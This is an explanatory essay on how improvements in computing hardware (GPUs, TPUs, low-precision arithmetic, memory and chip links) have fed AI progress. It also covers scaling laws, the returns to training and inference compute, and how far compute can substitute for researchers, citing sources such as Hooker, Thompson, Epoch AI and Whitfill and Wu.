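Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, developed Brook, a programming language that let scientists use GPUs without expressing their calculations as graphics operations. Nvidia hired Buck and in 2006 announced CUDA, software for programming its GPUs in a version of the common language C. CUDA worked on Nvidia's gaming cards as well as its professional ones, and it later made it harder for customers to switch to other companies' chips.

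Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a graphics processor (GPU) to train a neural network with 100 million parameters in about a day, instead of several weeks on an ordinary processor. For large networks, their GPU program was up to 70 times faster than one running on a dual-core CPU. To limit transfers over the slow connection between the graphics card and the rest of the computer, they kept the parameters in the card's own memory and sent the training examples in large batches.

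AlexNet's developers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, faced the same limits three years later. Each of their two graphics cards had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network they wanted. They put half of the network on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days. In that year's main image-recognition contest, their program's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They wrote that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results further.

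Going by the 70-fold speedup that Raina and colleagues measured, the same training run would have taken about two years on a dual-core processor. This estimate is rough because the chips and networks were different, but it shows why hardly anyone would have tried. A rich company could have used many processors at once, as Google did in 2012 when it trained a network with 16,000 CPU cores and the network learned to recognise cats. Hooker writes that another team did the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The team reported using three machines of about that size, but this was still a tiny fraction of Google's equipment.

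This is the clearest case of general growth in the computer industry benefiting AI. Gamers paid for the development of a cheap, fast chip, manufacturers kept improving it to compete for their business, and AI researchers bought the same chip at retail.

### How far was it luck?

Hooker calls the use of video-game GPUs for neural networks a "hardware fluke". Most of the methods behind modern neural networks existed by 1989, including backpropagation, the method for working out how to change each weight. Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that such networks needed many processors working in parallel, but the industry mostly sold CPUs, which are bad at multiplying large matrices. Some companies made neural-network chips in the 1980s and 1990s, but the chips had too few customers to stay in production.

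Part of it was luck. Nobody designed the first GPUs for neural networks, and if games had needed a different sort of arithmetic, AI researchers would have had no cheap parallel chip in 2012. But Nvidia deliberately opened its chips to other uses, and people who wanted to train neural networks were already looking for faster hardware. A large industry that makes many kinds of chips is also more likely to produce one that suits AI by accident. This supports Moravec's view, though such an accident may take a long time, and this one took more than twenty years.

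AlexNet also depended on advances other than hardware. It learned from photographs in ImageNet, a collection that researchers had published only in 2009, and its developers used newer training techniques. GPUs made the experiment practical, but researchers trying to train a network of that size in 1995 would have lacked training data as well as a fast chip.

Hooker argues more broadly that AI has repeatedly gone through a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Rule-based AI was popular for decades partly because the programming languages AI researchers favoured, Lisp and Prolog, handled logic well and neural networks badly.

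The lottery also affects what researchers try next. Capsule networks, designed to recognise objects better from unfamiliar angles, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion models, which are language models that refine a whole passage at once, could be held back in the same way, because chipmakers now optimise for the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer replaced earlier language networks partly because it processes all the tokens of a training text at once, while those networks processed them one by one.

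It is hard to know how much AI has lost this way. Hooker concedes that nobody can easily test whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks run slowly on GPUs, but this does not show that faster ones would have beaten their rivals. The transformer is better evidence for a weaker claim, that researchers favour methods that run well on the chips they have. If so, AI methods benefit from hardware growth partly because researchers chose methods that suit the hardware, and a new method that needs a different kind of chip would not benefit from the past decade's gains.

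### A fast lane and a slow lane

GPUs reached AI researchers through a mass market, but AI now has chips of its own. Thompson and Spanuth argued in 2018 that this was part of a general split in computing. They expected some applications to move to specialized chips and improve quickly, in a "fast lane", while the rest would be stuck with general-purpose chips that hardly improved.

Their main reason is that improvement in general-purpose chips had slowed. They cite US government figures in which performance per dollar rose by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by less than 10% a year after 2008. Suppose a company designs a special chip that is ten times as good as an ordinary one at a particular job. At 48% a year, ordinary chips catch up in about six years. A new design takes two to three years to develop, so the special chip would be on sale for only three or four years before then. At 10%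 a year, catching up takes 24 years, which makes the same chip a much better investment.

Thompson and Spanuth compare this with electric motors. In 1917 a household could buy a single motor for $11.50 and attach it to several appliances. Motors improved more slowly than computer chips later did, so manufacturers built a different motor into each appliance. If they had improved as fast, one cheap design might have ended up running everything from fans to blenders.

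Users of general-purpose chips also suffer when the most demanding customers switch to specialized chips, because those customers no longer fund improvements to general-purpose ones. Some applications can't switch, because their calculations don't suit a specialized chip or because too few people would buy one.

How much faster GPUs have improved than CPUs depends on the measure. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, GPUs' 32-bit performance per dollar grew only moderately faster after 2015 than CPUs' did on the most favourable test. The gap is much larger for AI, which can use chip features that most other programs cannot.

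### Matrix units and shorter numbers

One of these features is circuitry that only multiplies matrices. Google's TPU contains a large grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it in many calculations. Peake reports that the first TPU ran neural networks 29 times as fast as a CPU and used energy 80 times as efficiently. Nvidia added similar circuits, called tensor cores, to its V100 GPU in 2017.

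Another such improvement is low-precision arithmetic, or calculating with shorter numbers. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Halving the length of the numbers halves the data the chip has to move. Shorter numbers also need simpler multipliers, which take up less space, so designers can fit more of them on the chip. Nvidia added 8-bit arithmetic for AI training to its GPUs with the H100 in 2022 and 4-bit arithmetic with the Blackwell generation in 2024.

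Much of the recent increase in advertised speed comes from using shorter numbers. The B200, a Blackwell chip, can perform 9 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, nine times the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers, the B200 is only a little over twice as fast as the H100, and it joins two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one. Shorter numbers also keep the memory problem from getting worse. The H100 can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number, and the B200 can do about 560 in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit number.

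Neural networks can often tolerate such coarse numbers because each output adds up thousands of products, so many of the rounding errors cancel out. Developers still have to choose where to use coarse numbers. In Epoch AI's Kimi example, the weights have 4 bits, but the calculations that relate tokens to each other use 8.

Most other software benefits little from either feature. A payroll program can't round every salary to one of 16 values, and many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers because small errors build up over millions of steps. Databases and web browsers rarely multiply matrices at all. If a program spends 10% of its time on matrix multiplication, even an infinitely fast matrix unit would make the whole program only 11% faster.

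The gains reach AI quickly because AI companies now order chips designed for the work they do. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, reports that OpenAI's first chip took nine months to develop and that the companies disclosed few other details. If such short schedules become normal, ordinary chips will have even less time to catch up, and a company will risk less by designing for one kind of model. There would still be a risk that this kind of model goes out of use before the chips do.

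### Why agent capacity grew faster than compute

Raw compute has become a poor guide to how much AI work the world's chips can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and testing software. The 8-bit compute of all AI chips grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, so the average unit of compute could support almost 80% more agent work.

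The estimate uses an index that Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index rates chips by their memory and the links between them, as well as by FLOP/s. Memory and links matter a lot for agents, which have to keep track of long histories of instructions, files and earlier attempts. Epoch AI's earlier model represents an agent's request as 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input for 1,000 tokens of output. This much input makes the KV cache very large.

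Newer hardware has room for many more agents per chip, as a calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows. The model's KV cache takes up about 265 megabytes for 8,500 tokens, so an agent with a 128,000-token history needs about 4 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. After the model's 500 gigabytes of weights, it has room for about 33 agents, or four per chip. Nvidia's GB300 system links 72 chips with 288 gigabytes each. Because they can all share one copy of the weights, the system has room for about 4,800 agents, or 67 per chip. That is 16 times as many per chip, although each chip's 8-bit arithmetic is less than three times as fast as an H100's. Other limits make the real advantage smaller, but memory and links clearly account for a large part of it.

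Tests on real systems support this. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays recorded work by coding agents and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt of power at an acceptable speed. The GB300 system supports about 20 times as many as the H200, according to the trade site Forkast. Nvidia also advertises a gain of up to 20 times, and credits the fast links that let all of the system's 72 chips share the model and its caches. The worldwide gain is much smaller because most older chips are still running.

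The 4.6-fold figure is less certain than the comparison between two chips. Epoch AI's earlier analysis estimated that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and compute 3.4-fold, and found that inference capacity grew no faster than compute, even for long requests. That model did not treat links between chips separately, which may explain much of the difference. Some of the recent gain may also be hard to repeat, because going from eight linked chips to 72 is a bigger step than most new generations offer. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

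The gap also applies mainly to running models. Training on existing text depends more on arithmetic speed, so growth in FLOP/s is a better guide there. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, falls in between because the model must write many answers as it practises.

### When a hardware gain reaches AI

A hardware improvement makes AI systems faster or cheaper to build or run under these conditions:

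1. The AI methods in use can split their work among all the processors on offer. A new method that can't may miss out on gains that current models enjoy.
2. Memory bandwidth and capacity grow along with arithmetic speed, or the work reuses each number often enough that they don't have to.
3. For a model too large for one chip, the links between chips are fast enough to keep all of them busy.
4. If the gain comes from shorter numbers, the model still works well with the lower precision.
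5. Researchers can program the hardware without heroic effort, as they could with gaming cards after CUDA but hardly before.
6. Enough people buy the chip to pay for its design before ordinary chips catch up. It makes no difference to AI whether those people want to play games or train models.

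## How much capability does more computing buy?

When chips improve in a way that AI can use, a developer can train a larger model, train it on more text, or let it work longer on each question. All three usually make the model more capable, but with steeply diminishing returns. In many fields, each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by roughly the same amount.

### The scaling law for language models

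A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. (It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%.)

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

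> loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little training text. A and B determine how large these two losses are, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

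Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published values did not fit them. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. The corrected formula is:

> loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The formula implies that a developer should train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and so increase the model's size and the amount of text in proportion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, ten times the compute is enough for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. The table shows the formula's predictions.

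| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 2.290 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 32 billion | 632 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 2.025 |
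| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes about a third of the avoidable loss (the part above E). The last two rows extrapolate beyond the original experiments, which used models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on up to about 500 billion tokens. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that researchers still widely use this fitting method.

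From the first row to the last, compute grows 10,000-fold while the typical probability of the right token rises from 8% to 14%. This small gain can come from the tokens that are hardest to predict. For example, a model that already writes fluent English can get better at predicting the answer to a multiplication problem only by learning to multiply. The formula does not predict when a model will learn such a skill, so researchers have to measure abilities separately.

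### Chess, one doubling at a time

Chess has the longest record of such measurements. Elo points measure players' strength, and a player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should win about 76% of the game points in a match. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs since 1957 with the number of positions they could examine. Ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. A program that gains 73 Elo points should win about 60% of the game points against a formerly equal opponent, up from half. When IBM's engineers planned Deep Blue, they expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points.

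The returns diminish because each extra move a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it has to consider. If each player has ten possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead has to consider a million. Computing power therefore has to grow exponentially for the program to look further ahead at a steady rate.

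Exponential growth in hardware therefore produces steady progress in chess, and when that growth slows, progress slows in proportion. If computing power doubles every year, as it did in the late 1990s, programs gain about 73 points a year from it. Since 2015, performance per dollar for ordinary processors has doubled every six years on the most favourable measure. At that rate, programs gain about 12 points a year, unless their owners spend more.

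These estimates may overstate the effect of computing, since chess software also improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power, but they also cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a single 1994 personal computer.

A cleaner test is to have a program play a copy of itself that examines half as many positions. The chess program Houdini 3 gained about 300 points when the number of positions it examined per move doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, but only about 80 when it doubled from 2 million to 4 million. Even assuming a constant gain per doubling is too optimistic for chess at that level, perhaps because no program can play better than perfectly.

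### Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in four other fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
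| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The evidence is strongest for weather forecasting. Models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' size in every direction takes eight times as much computing. The average error of the US weather service's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Its computing power grew roughly a hundred-million-fold in that time, the equivalent of eight tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase cut the error by a third of a degree, the total improvement would be 2.7 degrees, close to the actual 2.8.

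The protein and oil results are much weaker. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems. They wanted to study four oil companies but trusted the data for only one, BP. BP's figure also doesn't account for the fact that drilling tends to get harder as companies use up the easy sites. The rate of improvement can't continue for long, because three such steps would take the success rate above 100%.

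Computing power and methods usually improve together, so a correlation does not prove that computing power caused the gains. Thompson and colleagues reply that practitioners have tested this directly. Weather forecasters, for instance, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours to find out whether a machine twice as fast would be worth buying. This is a good argument that more computing improves results, but it doesn't confirm the exact percentages. In Go, other factors explain about half the variation, including a much better search method that programmers introduced in 2006.

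The cost of each step depends on how quickly hardware gets cheaper. If a weather service uses a $10 million computer and prices stay the same, the next third of a degree requires a $100 million computer and the one after that a $1 billion computer. If the price of computing halves every two years, the service can wait six to seven years and get the first of those improvements for $10 million. Progress in these fields therefore depended heavily on Moore's law, although their computing budgets also grew by orders of magnitude over long periods.

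### Training compute and general ability

Language models do so many things that no single test is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. A program then found the numbers that fitted the results best. The method did not use training compute at all, yet capability turned out to rise in a roughly straight line with its logarithm:

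> capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the training methods and data, and k for how much a model gains from additional compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k separately from b by comparing models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained all the models in a family with the same methods. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 2.65, so a tenfold increase in compute equals a little over a third of the difference between them.

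The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this approach with different units, and GPT-5 scores 150 on it. The index has no maximum, so it can track progress after models have reached the top of individual benchmarks. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the larger one took ten times the compute. Epoch AI scores them at 98 and 114. But the 34-billion-parameter version scores a point below the 13-billion one, so scores rise only roughly in line with compute.

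The Llama 3.1 family gained less from compute. Its 405-billion-parameter model scores 14 points above its 8-billion-parameter one, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues also found a smaller k for this family and could not explain it. Because we have data on only three families, the return on compute could easily be a third higher or lower than the average of the three.

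Results on a single benchmark can be more abrupt. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Someone who looked only at the weaker models might have concluded that compute did not help. More compute also can't raise scores much on a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved.

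### Are steady gains a poor return?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that gains like these are "shockingly unimpressive" because AI companies have to multiply their compute repeatedly to get them. He is right about how much compute the gains require, but the value of each increase depends on what one measures.

Ho and colleagues also compared capability with the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Each one-unit increase in capability multiplies this length by about 40. Combined with their estimate of k, this means that ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks about four times as long. Steady gains on the capability scale therefore correspond to exponential growth in task length, though task length grows more slowly than compute. Both estimates behind this calculation are uncertain.

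Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, is worth about one standard deviation of human ability. The first tenfold increase would take a model from average to better than 84% of people, and the second to better than about 98%. The estimate relies partly on GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on human exams, which may overstate how useful the models are at work.

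Benchmarks in general have this problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026, staff gave six models real tasks from the organization's own work. None of the models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Practice and thinking time

Until 2024, developers got most of the benefit of more compute by training on larger collections of text. They have since also used it to let models practise through reinforcement learning and write out a long chain of reasoning at inference, before answering. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

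Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring the returns to practice. The share of maths problems that a model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

> gain = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on practice, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the largest possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model gets 91% of the largest possible gain with ten times C_mid and 99% with a hundred times C_mid, after which more practice of the same kind adds almost nothing.

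Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a training run and predicted the next 50,000 closely. Using 32-bit numbers instead of shorter ones in the model's last layer raised the curve's ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved, and larger models also had higher ceilings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size grows predictably with the compute available for training. Extra compute therefore adds more capability when developers also enlarge the model.

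Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from practice (reinforcement learning) and thinking time (inference), using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times as much.

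Practice through reinforcement learning still brought gains for little extra compute at first, because it made up so little of the total. If a company uses 1 unit of compute on practice and 100 on learning from text, ten times as much practice raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses 100 units on each, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading companies were close to this point, and that practice would stop bringing gains for little extra compute after another jump or two.

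Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord had very little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its original charts, and companies have probably found more efficient training methods since. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, one method gained more than twice as much as another from the same proportional increase in compute. GPT-5 had an ECI of 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 had one of 162 by June 2026, so overall progress had not slowed by then. These scores do not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

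A company pays for training once, but it pays for long thinking time every time someone asks a question. Epoch AI says this can be expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Cheaper hardware is one reason costs fall, along with smaller models and shorter reasoning.

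How much a model gains from more thinking time depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowing them between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. Models kept improving well beyond the usual limit on FrontierMath and on tests of cybersecurity and command-line work, but improved less on the other benchmarks. Newer models generally scored higher when given many tokens, so tests with a tight token limit can miss part of the progress between generations.

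### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more and more computing eventually do better than methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first tried to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while and then held them back. General methods, above all search and learning, later did better. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had put so much effort into knowledge that turned out to be unnecessary. Like Moravec, he explained the pattern by the falling price of computing, which favors methods that can use more of it.

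The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. For example, engineers chose the structure of image-recognition networks so that they would recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also collected and labelled the training photographs. Brooks added that Moore's law was slowing, which undermines a strategy of waiting for more computing.

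Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, objected that Sutton had said too little about data. A program can learn what it needs from plenty of examples, but when examples are scarce it needs human knowledge to fill the gaps. Go is an unusually easy case because a program that has the rules can generate as many games as it needs.

Language models have since strengthened Sutton's case, because they learned grammar and many facts without anyone writing them down as rules. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look best with little compute can be worse with a lot, as Sutton would expect. But their results also depended on many careful design choices, some of which raised a performance ceiling that more compute alone could not raise. Sutton's lesson is best read as advice about which methods to look for, not as a reason to think that any method will work with a big enough computer.

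### What compute can't replace

Hanson objected in 1998 that faster computers would not help with problems limited by knowledge, such as filling CYC with facts by hand. Learning from data turned much of this work into computation. The scaling law's rule of thumb is to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, the text of well over a million books. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their top speed would finish this training in three and a half days. CYC's team worked for more than a decade on a collection that was tiny by comparison.

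This works only if enough text exists. With 20 billion tokens, the formula's loss can't fall below 2.17 however large the model is, while a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens reaches 2.13. A shortage of text would slow progress gradually. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model in the table got ten times the compute but no new text, the loss would fall by 0.040, compared with 0.046 if there were enough text. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower it by a further 0.018 instead of 0.031. These figures are only illustrative because they lie far outside the range of the original experiments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that more compute for initial training still improves models, but that a shortage of data could slow progress before 2030.

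Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text, because a model produces its own attempts, but it needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A computer can quickly check a chess result, a numerical answer, or whether a program passes its tests. Even then, the model learns little from each attempt. A long solution may receive only a single "right" or "wrong", while human text gives the model something to learn from at every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as training on human text.

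More inference can also be wasted without a reliable way to check the answers. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information into a hierarchy, ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task. Combining the three answers by consensus or majority vote changed the average score by half a point or less. Using the correct answer to pick the best of the three raised it by 4.5 points. The model had often produced a better answer that the voting methods failed to select.

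Many practical questions have to be checked by experiment in the physical world. Biologists spent decades determining protein structures in the laboratory before AI systems could learn to predict them. A drug trial still takes months or years because researchers must wait to see what happens to the patients, and a faster chip can shorten only the design and analysis.

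## Can more computing replace more researchers?

A laboratory with a fixed budget can buy faster computers or hire more people to use them. When Hanson raised the idea of firing most AI researchers and giving the rest supercomputers in 1998, Moravec expected competition to lead companies to the best mix of computers and researchers.

### Moravec's staffing model

Four days later Moravec worked out an example. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, human-level AI needs a computer with 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 1,000 workstations spends $200 million a year and waits about 20 years for a workstation that fast, because a millionfold increase takes 20 doublings.

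Moravec then reduced the staff and gave the remaining researchers bigger computers. The last two columns show the results if the laboratory spends its whole $200 million.

| Researchers | Workstations' worth of computing each (Moravec) | AI arrives in year (Moravec) | Yearly cost of Moravec's plan | Computing each for $200 million | Years until AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | $200 million | 1 | 19.9 |
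| 500 | 2 | 19 | $150 million | 3 | 18.3 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | $112.5 million | 15 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | $101 million | 199 | 12.3 |

Moravec divided the original hardware budget among the remaining researchers but forgot to add the money saved on salaries. With 500 researchers, salaries take $50 million and leave $150 million for computers, which triples each person's computing instead of doubling it. Correcting the mistake makes little difference, because even for the ten researchers it only doubles his figure for computing, and a doubling is worth one year.

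A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the number of researchers has no effect on how much they discover. The 1,000 researchers put in 20,000 years of work before AI arrives, and the ten put in 140. Moravec did not believe ten people could develop AI. He thought it would take a great deal of trial and error, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a "production function", a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers make with a given amount of computing. He pointed out that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

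### The missing formula

Economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. For AI research it looks like this:

> research effort = (s × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity and s is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use its limiting form, compute^s × labour^(1−s), known as the Cobb–Douglas function.

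Suppose compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weight. The table shows how much research effort a laboratory gets if its computing grows but its staff stays the same size.

| Elasticity | 10 times the compute | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity above 1, computing and researchers are substitutes, and adding computing alone can increase research almost in proportion. At exactly 1, research still grows without limit, but more slowly. Below 1, they are complements, and research effort approaches a ceiling (2 in this example) because the laboratory's computers can run far more experiments than its staff can think of or interpret. At 0, extra computers are useless without extra people.

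The elasticity also determines how many researchers a laboratory should employ as computing gets cheaper. Over ten years, computing becomes about 1,000 times cheaper. If Moravec's laboratory of 1,000 researchers keeps its $200 million budget over that time and the elasticity is 2, it gets the most research by spending 99.9% of the money on computing and keeping two researchers. With an elasticity of 1, it should keep all 1,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, it should almost double its staff to 1,940, because the remaining 3% of the budget still buys 62 times as much computing as before.

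### Two answers from the same companies

One way to measure the elasticity is therefore to look at how AI companies changed their mix of computers and staff as computing got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute each company used for research, which gave them 27 yearly observations.

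If companies choose the cheapest mix, compute per employee should follow this rule:

> ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per employee, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computers very good substitutes for researchers.

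But AI models grew enormously over the same decade. To learn whether an idea works in a leading model, a researcher may need to test it at nearly full size, especially since some algorithms bring much larger gains at large scale. So Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, measuring compute by the number of near-full-size experiments it could run. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and vice versa.

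The results differ so much because the price of computing rose by one measure and fell by the other. Compared with a researcher's salary, a single operation became much cheaper, while a near-full-size experiment became more expensive. In both cases companies shifted their spending from staff to computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they were probably using it to replace staff, but if it was getting more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

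The first estimate is fragile. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, and it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used only data from 2020 onwards. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies that compute and researchers are complements rather than substitutes, and 1.49 is too uncertain to rule out a value below 1.

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate stays near or below zero in all their tests, but it depends on an assumption about research compute, for which they had almost no data. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This holds the number of near-full-size experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs whose changes they want to study. They acknowledge that the estimate could be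 "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

The ratio of experiment compute to final training compute is itself in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much. If the ratio was off by a constant factor, the elasticity would not be affected, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the factor was constant.

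### Five decades of papers and patents

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied a much longer period with the Cobb–Douglas function. They took the weights from American research and development firms in general. These firms paid about 80% of the value they produced to their employees, and under standard assumptions an input's share of income equals its exponent:

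> research output = productivity × compute^0.2 × labour^0.8

Doubling the compute raises output by 15%, and doubling the staff raises it by 74%. A laboratory that loses half its researchers needs 16 times as much computing to maintain its output. By this formula, Moravec's ten-researcher plan would start with about 3% of the research output of the 1,000-researcher plan, even after he spent the saved salaries on computers.

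Douglas and Verstyuk compared the formula with the number of AI papers and patents since the 1970s. Computing power had doubled about every two years and papers and patents about every ten. An exponent of 0.2 roughly explains this, because it takes five doublings of compute to double output. (The full model also includes growth in the number of computer scientists.)

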